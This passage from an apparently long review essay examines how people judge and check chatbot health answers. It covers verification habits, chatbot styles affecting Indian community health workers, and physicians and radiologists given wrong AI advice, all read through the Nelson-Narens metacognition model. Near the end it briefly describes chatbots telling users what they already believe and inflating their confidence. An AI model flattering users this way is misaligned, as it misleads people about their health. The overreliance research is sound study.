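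The timing of the measurements makes both relationships hard to interpret. Participants rated a question's difficulty after answering it, so someone who had found a website contradicting the chatbot would have had good reason to call the question hard. Yazan and colleagues describe trust as something people brought to the experiment, but measured it at the end. By then, people who had checked may have caught the chatbot making mistakes, so some of the distrust could be a result of checking rather than a cause of it.

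The split between people who always checked and people who never did doesn't depend on these ratings, but it may exaggerate how fixed their habits are. The researchers wrote most of the questions to be difficult for chatbots, and all six were obscure, so somebody who checks whenever they are unsure could easily have checked every one. In written comments, 33 participants said they always checked, 51 did not mention checking, and 115 described checking under certain conditions. Only 54 participants' records show such selective checking.

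Checking did not seem to help much. The number of ordinary websites people visited had no detectable relationship with accuracy. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so something else about them may explain their higher accuracy.

Checking was probably less useful because the researchers picked the most common misleading answer in search results for each question. On the biodiversity question, the wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia article ranks above Colombia, the right answer. The reason participants gave most often for choosing an answer was that several sources agreed on it. Anyone who stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot could have become more confident in the wrong answer. In the Nelson-Narens model, people stop when an answer seems good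 enough, and a second source with the same mistake can make a wrong answer seem good enough. A drug dose may be easier to check, because the official prescribing information should settle it.

### What a warm style changed

About half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style. It gave the same answers as the neutral chatbot, but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional language, and ended by offering to continue the conversation. The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers.

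The chatbot's warm style did seem to affect whether people agreed with it. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = .030). When it was right, they were 1.9 times as high (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the two estimates are too close to suggest that warmth affected wrong answers more than right ones.

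Warmth more likely lowered the threshold for accepting any answer, much as the random high-confidence labels did in Warren's experiment. Even this is uncertain, because the effect was not significant for right and wrong answers combined (p = .077).

### Doubts and habits

A check prompted by doubt happens only if something in the answer seems wrong, whereas a person with a fixed habit has decided whether to check before reading it. The third prediction is consistent with checks prompted by doubt but gives no reason to expect fixed habits.

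Better monitoring can improve the choices of people who check when in doubt, as it did for the students who wrote keywords some time after reading and then chose better texts to reread. For people who always check or never check, it would not change whether they check. People who always check can also catch errors they would never have suspected.

Over a longer period, few people describe themselves as always or never checking. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did, while the other 94.7% verified them some of the time. These results may differ so much from the split in Yazan's experiment because the survey covered everything people use chatbots for, while the experiment covered six similar questions in one sitting. A person who always looks up medicines and never looks up recipes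 would be a selective checker in the survey, but would appear to have a fixed habit in an experiment about either subject.

The reasons people gave for checking fit a mixture of doubt about particular claims and general policies about when to check. In the survey, 58.5% said they checked to make sure their own information was accurate, 52.2% to be sure before sharing it, and 38.9% because the subject was important. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when something seemed obviously false. Respondents in *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* said they were more likely to check health claims when they were uncertain about them or had never heard them before, when the issue was serious and could affect them, or when they were thinking of spending money.

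People who doubt a chatbot do not always check its answer. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a study of Reddit posts, describes a person who uploaded MRI images to ChatGPT while waiting for the results. They wrote that they knew AI could not diagnose and that they probably should not have done it. This is only weak evidence against the third prediction, which concerns cases where checking is easy, because a patient waiting for scan results has no easy way to check a chatbot's reading of the images.

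Surveys also disagree about whether trust discourages checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked them before acting on them. Two thirds said they double-checked, and the correlation between trust and checking was .01. Excluding five people who gave the same response to every item changed it to −.12, which was still not significant. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, so it could have missed a modest relationship. It also relied on self-reports, and people may like to think of themselves as careful.

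Studies that observe how people use a chatbot's sources, or ask what they remember doing, find less checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. People may check chatbots less partly because they act on the advice less often.

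### When checking pays

Someone who accepts a wrong answer without checking may have missed the error or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. An example with invented numbers shows when that decision would be reasonable.

Suppose that following a wrong health answer does 100 units of harm. A check costs 2 units of time and effort and catches 80% of errors. It never leads the reader to reject a right answer. If a share *p* of answers is wrong, the average cost per answer is

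never checking: 100*p*

always checking: 2 + 20*p*.

When 5% of answers are wrong, never checking gives a loss of 5.0 and always checking gives a loss of 3.0. When 1% are wrong, the losses are 1.0 and 2.2. The losses are equal when 2.5% of answers are wrong, and below that rate never checking gives the smaller loss.

The risk of checking only doubted answers depends on how well people can tell which answers to doubt. The readers of GPT-3's answers rejected 13% of the inaccurate ones and 5% of the accurate ones. In the survey with plain errors, people failed to accept 77% of the inaccurate answers and 25% of the accurate ones. Suppose that readers check every answer they doubt at these rates and accept the rest.

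| Strategy | Cost with 5% wrong | Cost with 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Always check | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Check doubted answers, subtle errors | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Check doubted answers, plain errors | 2.5 | 0.9 |

For example, when errors are subtle and 5% of answers are wrong, readers check 5.4% of all answers, at a cost of 0.11. They check 13% of the wrong answers and find the error in 80% of those, so they catch about a tenth of all errors. The remaining errors cost 4.48, bringing the total cost to 4.6.

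Checking only doubted answers gives the lowest loss at both error rates when errors are plain. When errors are subtle, it is hardly better than never checking, because readers doubt so few of the wrong answers. They could check more by acting on slighter doubts, but this would be little better than always checking. With 5% of answers wrong and a d′ of 0.5, their best strategy is to check almost nine answers in ten, which gives a loss of 2.96, compared with 3.00 for checking everything. With 1% wrong, the best selective strategy gives a loss of 0.99, compared with 1.00 for never checking.

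A fixed habit can therefore be sensible for people who have little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. Many of Yazan's participants may have been in this position, since they knew so little about the topics. They also lost little by being wrong, because a correct answer earned only ten pence, about half a minute's pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. Participants did not know that half the answers were wrong, and someone who expected most of them to be right could reasonably have decided not to search. One participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it". This is deference, but the experiment can't show whether it came from a sensible judgment that searching wasn't worth the effort or from habit alone.

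There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people did this. Blanchard and colleagues list the task as solving mazes with simulated AI advice, which is very different from making a decision about medicine. Two of the young people Warren and colleagues interviewed described a similar trade-off. One said a confidence figure would help them decide how much research to do themselves, and the other said they would probably not read a source if they were in a rush.

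Checking a health answer can require anything from a minute on a website to a doctor's appointment that someone can't afford. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults in a US poll had used AI for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, but some had trouble affording or getting care. If the burden of a check is 10 units instead of 2, always checking is worthwhile only when more than 12.5% of answers are wrong. But if a wrong answer does 1,000 units of harm and the burden of a check is still 2, always checking is worthwhile once more than 0.25% are wrong. A person could therefore reasonably accept a chatbot's advice about a mild cold without checking it, but look up every dose it gives for a child.

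### What reasonable deference lets through

Never checking lets every error through, even when it is the strategy with the least combined harm and effort. Suppose 1% of 1,000 answers are wrong. A person who never checks accepts 10 wrong answers, which do 1,000 units of harm. Checking every answer would prevent 800 units of harm but take 2,000 units of effort. Not checking is therefore better on average, but the people who receive the 10 wrong answers are still harmed. An experiment that counts accepted errors as overreliance would include all 10, although the person might have followed the best available strategy and misjudged nothing.

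A more accurate chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors people accept. For example, if 5% of answers are wrong and a person who checks them all misses a fifth of the errors, they accept errors in 1% of answers. If the chatbot improves until only 1% of answers are wrong and the person sensibly stops checking, they save effort but still accept errors in 1% of answers. Lijo derives a similar result from a model in which people choose how long to check. As long as some checking is worthwhile, a better AI reduces checking time but leaves the rate of undetected errors the same.

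This reasoning also assumes that people know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, which they rarely do. In the example, someone would need 119 right answers in a row, each confirmed by a check that misses no errors, to be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of answers are wrong. Patients are unlikely to keep such a record. They can go by whether past answers seemed helpful, but wrong answers can seem helpful too. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026).

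Overestimating the chatbot's accuracy causes a larger loss here than underestimating it. If a person thinks 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 5%, they stop checking, and their expected loss is 5.0 instead of 3.0. If they make the opposite mistake, they check everything, and their expected loss is 2.2 instead of 1.0. Lijo also finds that, when errors are common enough, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten causes almost five times as much loss as overestimating it by the same factor.

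Occasional checks can therefore be useful even when no single answer seems worth checking, because they show people how far to trust the chatbot. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes this point about AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. As errors become rarer, checking does less to catch them and more to keep people's trust in line with the system's reliability. For health answers, this works only if the source people check against is good enough to expose the chatbot's mistakes.

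## Experiments: community health workers and physicians given wrong AI advice

A person who already knows the right answer can check a chatbot with almost no effort. For example, a health worker who remembers when babies should get a vaccine can catch a wrong date without opening a website. The second prediction is that readers catch an error only when they know something that contradicts it. If that is right, medical training should help people catch errors.

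### Health workers and four chatbot styles

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women whom the public health system recruits from their own communities to support mothers and newborns. They typically have a high-school education. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. These 61 had 15 years' experience on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

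The researchers made WhatsApp mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same advice in different styles. When asked about the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the neutral chatbot said babies should get it at birth, or within the first year if they missed it. Another said 84% of ASHAs in the area followed this schedule. A friend-like chatbot attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow ASHA, and a health-department chatbot cited official guidelines in formal language.

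Each ASHA read four answers and said whether she would follow each one. Two concerned routine matters with a clear official rule, and two concerned situations where the rule is hard to apply, such as a mother who wants to give birth in a health facility against her family's wishes. About half the answers were wrong. The questions came from the government's training curriculum for ASHAs, so participants had in principle learned the right answers.

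On the routine questions, the ASHAs followed 50 of 59 right answers (84.7%) and 37 of 63 wrong ones (58.7%). On the harder questions, they followed 53 of 62 right answers (85.5%) and 37 of 60 wrong ones (61.7%). Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the harder situations weakened the ASHAs' ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the gap between the two rates shrank by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

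The chatbot's style made a much larger difference. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper, and d′ is calculated as in the earlier experiments.

| Chatbot | Routine: right answers followed | Routine: wrong answers followed | Harder: right answers followed | Harder: wrong answers followed | d′, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 15 | 0.9 |
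| What most ASHAs do | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 15 | 0.3 |
| Friend-like | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | −0.5 |
| Health department | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 14 | 2.7 |

On routine questions, ASHAs followed 90% of the friend-like chatbot's wrong advice and 9.1% of the health department's. Part of this difference came from a change in the acceptance threshold. Across all questions, they followed 58 of the friend-like chatbot's 64 answers (91%), right or wrong, compared with 39 of the neutral chatbot's 58 (67%).

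But a change in threshold cannot explain the result for the health-department chatbot. If its style had only made ASHAs stricter, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. Instead they followed 35 of its 39 right answers, a slightly higher share than for any other chatbot, and only 2 of its 25 wrong ones. With the friend-like chatbot, they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones. The negative d′ is probably due to chance, since it depends on ASHAs rejecting four right answers and two wrong ones.

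The fifth prediction is that stakes and costs move only the threshold. Style is not a stake, but randomly placed labels and hedges also moved mainly the threshold, and the warm style in Yazan's experiment may have done the same. A style that changes discrimination is therefore surprising.

### Why an official style might help

Wadhwa and colleagues think the formal style slowed the ASHAs down. One of them said, "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". Another said she had not stopped to think when the friend-like chatbot confirmed something she did every day.

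If this is right, the style affected how much of their own knowledge the ASHAs used. The fifth prediction wouldn't cover that, because an ASHA has her training as well as the text. Anything that makes her recall her training gives her new information about the answer, much as looking it up would. Higher stakes might also prompt recall by making people think harder, so the prediction should hold only for readers who have nothing relevant left to remember.

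However, the evidence for slowing down comes from interviews. The researchers report no response times, and people are often unaware of what their feelings of knowing depend on.

Another possible explanation is that the wording of some wrong answers made them much easier to compare with what ASHAs had learned. For example, when a family opposed a birth in a health facility, both chatbots recommended the same action but made different claims. The health-department chatbot said that official guidelines told ASHAs not to insist, which an ASHA who remembered her training could recognise as false. The friend-like chatbot said that an ASHA at the local health centre had stopped counselling when a family resisted. That could well be true, and nothing in the training contradicts it. Similarly, in Glenberg's experiment, students found more contradictions when the wording directed them to an earlier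 statement.

Following a colleague's example may also be reasonable when the official rule is impractical. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that advice from peers usually serves ASHAs well because peers know what families will accept. The danger is that a chatbot can sound like a colleague without having her experience or being accountable to anyone.

One ASHA described noticing a problem and accepting the advice anyway. The friend-like chatbot told her that a child who missed the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused. But the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she thought it might be a new rule she hadn't learned yet. Her confusion was the error signal that Glenberg's account requires, but she found an innocent explanation for it. Anyone whose field sometimes changes its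 guidelines can explain away an error in this way.

In a separate task, ASHAs compared the chatbots in pairs. They chose the friend-like one, whose errors they caught least often, in 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the health-department one in 11 of 61. An organisation that picked a chatbot based on staff preference would therefore have picked the friend-like one.

### How much the small numbers matter

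The 9.1% comes from a single ASHA among 11. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 41%. The plausible range for the friend-like chatbot's 18 of 20 is 68% to 99%. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two styles is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if five more ASHAs had followed the health department's wrong answers, the total would have been 7 of 25, or 28%, about half the rate for the neutral chatbot.

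Comparisons with the neutral chatbot are less conclusive. On the routine questions, the improvement in discrimination with the health-department style was barely significant (p = .040), and the decline with the friend-like style was not significant (p = .095). The paper gives the same estimates for the harder questions, which must be a mistake, because those estimates fit only the routine data.

There were only five questions of each type, and the researchers did not balance them perfectly across the chatbots. With eleven wrong answers spread over five questions, or about two per question, one chatbot's errors may by chance have been easier to spot. The allocation also seems to have differed slightly from the plan, because each ASHA should have seen each chatbot once, giving 61 answers per chatbot, but the counts are 58 for two of them and 64 for the others. None of this is likely to explain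 the gap between 8% and 94%, but the exact d′ of 2.7 deserves little confidence.

The study also provides less evidence about training than about style. It had no untrained comparison group, and the ASHAs' years of experience and education had no significant effect on which advice they followed. It does show that people can follow more than half of the wrong answers to questions their training covered.

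### Physicians who answered first

Wadhwa and colleagues could not tell whether a particular ASHA knew the right answer to a particular question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having participants answer before they saw the AI's advice. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, most of them specialists with at least four years' experience after residency.

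Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 responses in all. After each response, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system the researchers had built. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then uses a language model, in this case Llama-4 Scout, to choose an answer and cite passages. Physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own.

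Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. This ratio depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, which the published counts imply was 87.5% for CORA. Physicians who responded to advice in the same way would have gained less from a less accurate system.

Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures, developed by Schemmer and colleagues, that consider right and wrong advice separately.

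- Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted the AI's answer when they had first been wrong and the AI was right. They did so in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance is how often physicians kept their own answer when they had first been right and the AI was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who never changed an answer would score the reverse. Physicians scored well above zero on both, so they were using some judgement. At these rates, the AI would help overall if it were right in more than about 36% of the disagreements in which either it or the physician was right. In the study, it was right in 78% of them.

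The 48 cases are the most direct test of knowledge in any of these experiments. In each case the physician had just chosen the right answer, and in 17 of them the physician switched to a wrong one. The other six harmful changes came after CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, and may have been slips. Some of the 17 right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. The researchers did not ask physicians how sure they were of their first answers, so there is no way to tell whether those who switched were the ones with doubts.

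In another 44 cases, the physician and CORA were both wrong, and no physician then found the right answer, as the second prediction implies for people without the relevant knowledge. This result also partly addresses a weakness of the study, which had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. If a second look were enough to improve accuracy, physicians should have corrected some of these 44 answers. But the questions may have been unusually hard, and a wrong suggestion may have discouraged further thought.

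Physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. They stayed wrong 61 times when CORA had the right answer, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that a health worker who rejects good advice falls back on the existing standard of care, while one who follows bad advice may introduce a new error. That argument is weaker for a physician whose first answer was wrong, because rejecting good advice leaves the error uncorrected.

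### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Whether physicians changed their minds depended strongly on what they thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

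In these disagreements, physicians saw a supporting citation for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so relying on apparent support helped them more often than it hurt them. People similarly benefit overall from trusting answers that come to mind easily. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, most physicians chose that answer over their own right one. In terms of the Nelson-Narens model, seeing support lowered the threshold for accepting CORA's answer.

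No passage could really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think many of the misleading passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. A physician who recognises the topic and finds the passage sound may not notice that it fails to establish the answer. The researchers had also highlighted the sentences most relevant to the question, which saved physicians from reading whole documents but may have made the missing evidence harder to notice.

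The link between citations and decisions is a correlation. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations to answers at random, and physicians judged the passages after seeing what CORA had chosen. A physician who was unsure of their first answer might have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch. Physicians were instructed to judge support separately from whether the answer was correct, but they may not have managed to. The numbers are also small, so the plausible range for the 34.8% is wide, from 17% to 53%, though it lies well below the range of 79% to 100% for answers without apparent support.

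Official backing seems to have had opposite effects in the two studies, with ASHAs detecting errors better when it was present and physicians detecting them worse. One difference is that the ASHAs saw only a statement about the guidelines' content, which they could compare with their training. The physicians saw passages from real guidelines and a real textbook, which gave them a reason to think their own knowledge was incomplete.

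### Experience, and training about AI

Comparing people with different amounts of experience on the same cases shows more clearly what expertise adds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

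| Radiologists | Correct readings | Correct readings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists were much more accurate, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, also found that wrong AI feedback affected less experienced readers more. It lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students, compared with 4.8 among all participants. Both studies used images with no fluent text, so people can defer to wrong advice even without fluency.

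*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Besides their medical training, all had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

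Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped. It also had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference could come from the wrong-advice group missing the benefit of right advice rather than being harmed by the errors. Still, the result shows that physicians who have learned to expect mistakes from a chatbot can remain vulnerable to particular ones, a limitation that general training in scepticism shares with general disclaimers.

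### Evaluators who went looking for errors

The physicians in these experiments were trying to answer medical questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, by Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), physicians checked existing answers for mistakes. The study compared answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and from physicians to 70 real questions about medication that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience read both answers to each question and noted whether either contained false information.

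| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers with an error | Physicians' answers with an error | Typical rating of ChatGPT's language (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year) | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 4 |
| Advanced (4 years) | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 5 |
| Expert (23 years) | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 3 |

The expert reported the most errors, but the advanced evaluator, who had four years' experience, reported fewer than the beginner. The expert found an error in at least 16 ChatGPT answers that the advanced evaluator passed. The three agreed poorly about errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .486, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers had set .667 as the minimum. Yet the three agreed almost perfectly about which of two answers was better (.943), nearly always preferring the physician's. They evidently found it much easier to tell which of two answers was worse than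 to tell whether an answer contained a false statement, but a patient with a single chatbot answer has nothing to compare it with.

Krichevsky and colleagues say that the number of errors detected reflected expertise. We can't confirm this from the counts, because there was no independent list of the errors. The expert also reported the most errors in physicians' answers, so the expert may have applied a stricter standard as well as noticing more. Some evaluators counted omissions as errors, which would lower agreement even if all of them had noticed the same things. All three evaluators could almost always tell which answers came from ChatGPT, and may have read those more suspiciously.

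The evaluators who rated ChatGPT's language more highly found fewer errors in its answers. The first prediction would lead us to expect this pattern if well-written text made errors harder to notice. But three evaluators are far too few to test the prediction, and an evaluator who found many errors might have rated the language lower because of them.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were crude. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Many health professionals would see at once that these claims were false, but a patient who did not recognise the names would find nothing odd in them.

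### What knowledge adds

The evidence partly supports the second prediction. More experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong advice more often, and physicians who were initially wrong never corrected themselves when the AI was wrong too. But in several of these experiments, people with relevant knowledge accepted errors often enough that their knowledge cannot be the main factor in the outcome.

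To catch an error, readers have to recall what they know while reading the answer, and trust it more than the chatbot. The friend-like style may have interfered with recall. Apparent support from a citation seems to have weakened physicians' trust in what they had already recalled and written down. A physician who has just given a different answer can see that the AI disagrees, so the second failure lies in judging which answer is more likely to be right.

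Even for an expert, it is often sensible to side with an AI that is usually right. CORA was right in most of its disagreements with physicians. When no citation seemed to support it and either it or the physician was right, CORA was right two thirds of the time. If physicians had resisted it more firmly, they would have kept more of their 48 right answers, but they would also have corrected fewer of their 171 wrong ones unless they could tell which disagreements to resist.

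## Where a model of one's own memory does not fit a chatbot's text

A person who reads a health answer can judge whether they have understood it and whether it is right. The wrong answer in Warren's experiment gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day, which is five times the correct dose. A reader can fully understand that sentence, know that they understand it, and still take the wrong dose.

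Nelson and Narens's model applies as written to judgements of understanding. Understanding a text is one of the reader's own mental processes, so it can be the object level, and the feeling of having understood is monitoring. This monitoring can be inaccurate when people use chatbots. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to encourage deeper thinking, using 85 participants and two learning tasks. People who used the standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot, although they learned the least. Perceived and actual understanding matched best in a design built around "future-self explanations", which also demanded more mental effort.

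Judging whether the dose is right is different, because the process that produced the dose took place outside the reader. Applying the model here requires putting the chatbot at the object level. The five predictions assume that people judge a chatbot's answers much as they judge their own learning, and there are four reasons to doubt this.

### Readers see only the output

People who try to remember a fact notice how quickly it comes to mind and what else they recall with it, but someone reading a chatbot's answer gets only the finished text. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, point out that a conversational answer does not normally show which statements the system retrieved, inferred or generated, so strong and weak evidence can look the same in one paragraph.

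Nelson and Narens report two experiments on how much access to one's own memory improves predictions about it. One person, the Target, answered general-knowledge questions until they had missed 15, then ranked those 15 by how likely they were to recognise the right answer. An Observer watched the Target struggle with the questions and ranked them by how likely the Target was to recognise the answer. A Judge made the same ranking without ever seeing the Target. All three predicted the Target's later performance better than chance. Targets predicted it significantly better than Judges, while Observers fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

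A chatbot's reader is most like the Observer, who sees the answers but not the process behind them. Losing the inside view therefore reduces accuracy but does not eliminate it. Statistics about other people can even predict better than the inside view. In another experiment, people's own feelings of knowing predicted which missed answers they would recognise (gamma = .28) less well than the share of people who generally got each question right (gamma = .38). When Calogero, working in the same laboratory, showed people those shares as they made their judgements, their accuracy was .58, compared with .40 for people who did not see them.

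A patient could in principle use similar statistics, such as how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong, but few patients have them. The Judges were also people predicting another person, so they had a fair idea of which questions would be hard. Chatbot users lack this advantage because quite different questions may be hard for a chatbot.

The chatbot may produce a useful signal about its own errors that the reader never sees. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the Nelson-Narens model to 20 language models, using 524 questions that were not chosen to test medical knowledge. After each answer, the language model had to keep or withdraw it. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was 39 points. Five others kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more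 than 90% of its answers, although it was almost always right.

Showing readers these decisions would help with some models but not others. It might also fail when readers most needed it. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models answered all of them wrong and kept every answer.

### Ease no longer separates right from wrong

Ease of recall is a useful guide to one's own memory because well-learned facts come to mind easily. The polish of a chatbot's sentence has no similar link to its truth, and the right and wrong labetalol answers differed only in their numbers.

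Easy text may also make people less likely to stop and think. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a recurring pattern, especially among novices, in which instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally trigger monitoring, so people accept the answers instead of checking them.

However, ease of reading depends on the reader as well as the text. A claim that fits what someone already knows is probably easier to take in than one that clashes with it, so ease may still be some guide to accuracy for a reader who knows the subject. Readers also have other cues, since the people who rejected the claim that heartburn is never dangerous did so even though the sentence was short and plain.

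If losing ease as a guide seriously impaired people's judgement, they should be worse at recognising errors in a chatbot's work than in their own. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides a comparison. In its second study, 452 people answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and rated their confidence in each answer. One group of 245 had to consult ChatGPT-4o on every problem, and the other 207 people worked alone.

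A randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time in the ChatGPT group and 61% in the other group. Both figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.4. The chatbot did not make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but both groups were poor at it. The result may not apply to medicine, because a sentence about labetalol, unlike a logic problem, doesn't contain the information a reader needs to check it.

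### Most users lack a working model of the chatbot

Nelson and Narens held that the meta level needs a model of what it supervises. They took this idea from Conant and Ashby (1970), who argued that a system cannot steer a changing process towards a goal without a model of that process.

Fernandes's first study suggests that people's models of chatbots are inaccurate and do not improve much with use. Its 246 participants all worked through the same 20 problems with ChatGPT. On average, they estimated beforehand that the AI alone would solve 16.5 of the problems, and afterwards that it would solve 17.7. The AI actually averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

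Both estimates are probably a little too high. The answers vary more than is possible on a scale that ends at 20, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers. But the rise also appears in groups without this problem. Among the 59 people who scored 14, the average estimate rose from 16.5 to 17.7, and among the 22 with the highest scores it rose from 16.3 to 18.0. Experience with 20 problems had made their estimates of the chatbot less accurate, presumably because nobody told them which answers were right.

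Knowing about AI did not seem to help people judge their own answers. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their own scores more, with correlations of about .2. In the second study, their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. These correlations are small, and people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their understanding of AI.

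A reader may not need a very detailed model, though. Conant and Ashby's argument is about systems that steer a process. Someone deciding whether to look up a dose only needs a rough idea of how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, because they aren't trying to change how it works. People can learn this from feedback, as they did in Jones's experiment when they found out the correct answer after each conversation.

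Beliefs about what a chatbot is seem to matter less. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing language models as companions may lead people to attribute more mental capacities to them. The descriptions had little effect on how much people relied on the models for facts, although describing them as machines may have reduced reliance on inconsistent answers. A person can be wrong about whether a chatbot thinks and still have a usable estimate of its error rate.

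### A chatbot adapts to its user

Monitoring and control connect two unequal levels, and Nelson and Narens state that the object level has no model of the meta level. They also describe arrangements that do not qualify as a relation between a meta level and an object level. One is symmetric, which they illustrate with two department chairmen discussing their departments. Each learns from the other and may influence him, so neither is the meta level. In another, a spy, or a time traveller who may not affect history, has information about a system but no control over it.

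In most of the experiments with wrong health answers, readers were like the spy, because they could read the chatbot's answer but not change it. They could still control what they believed and, in some experiments, what they looked up. A real conversation is more like the two chairmen, because the user's words affect the chatbot's replies and those replies affect what the user asks next.

This becomes a serious problem when a chatbot tells people what they already believe. Suppose someone is 60% sure that their headache comes from eye strain. They ask a chatbot that they think is right 80% of the time, and it agrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability of eye strain is now

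(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%.

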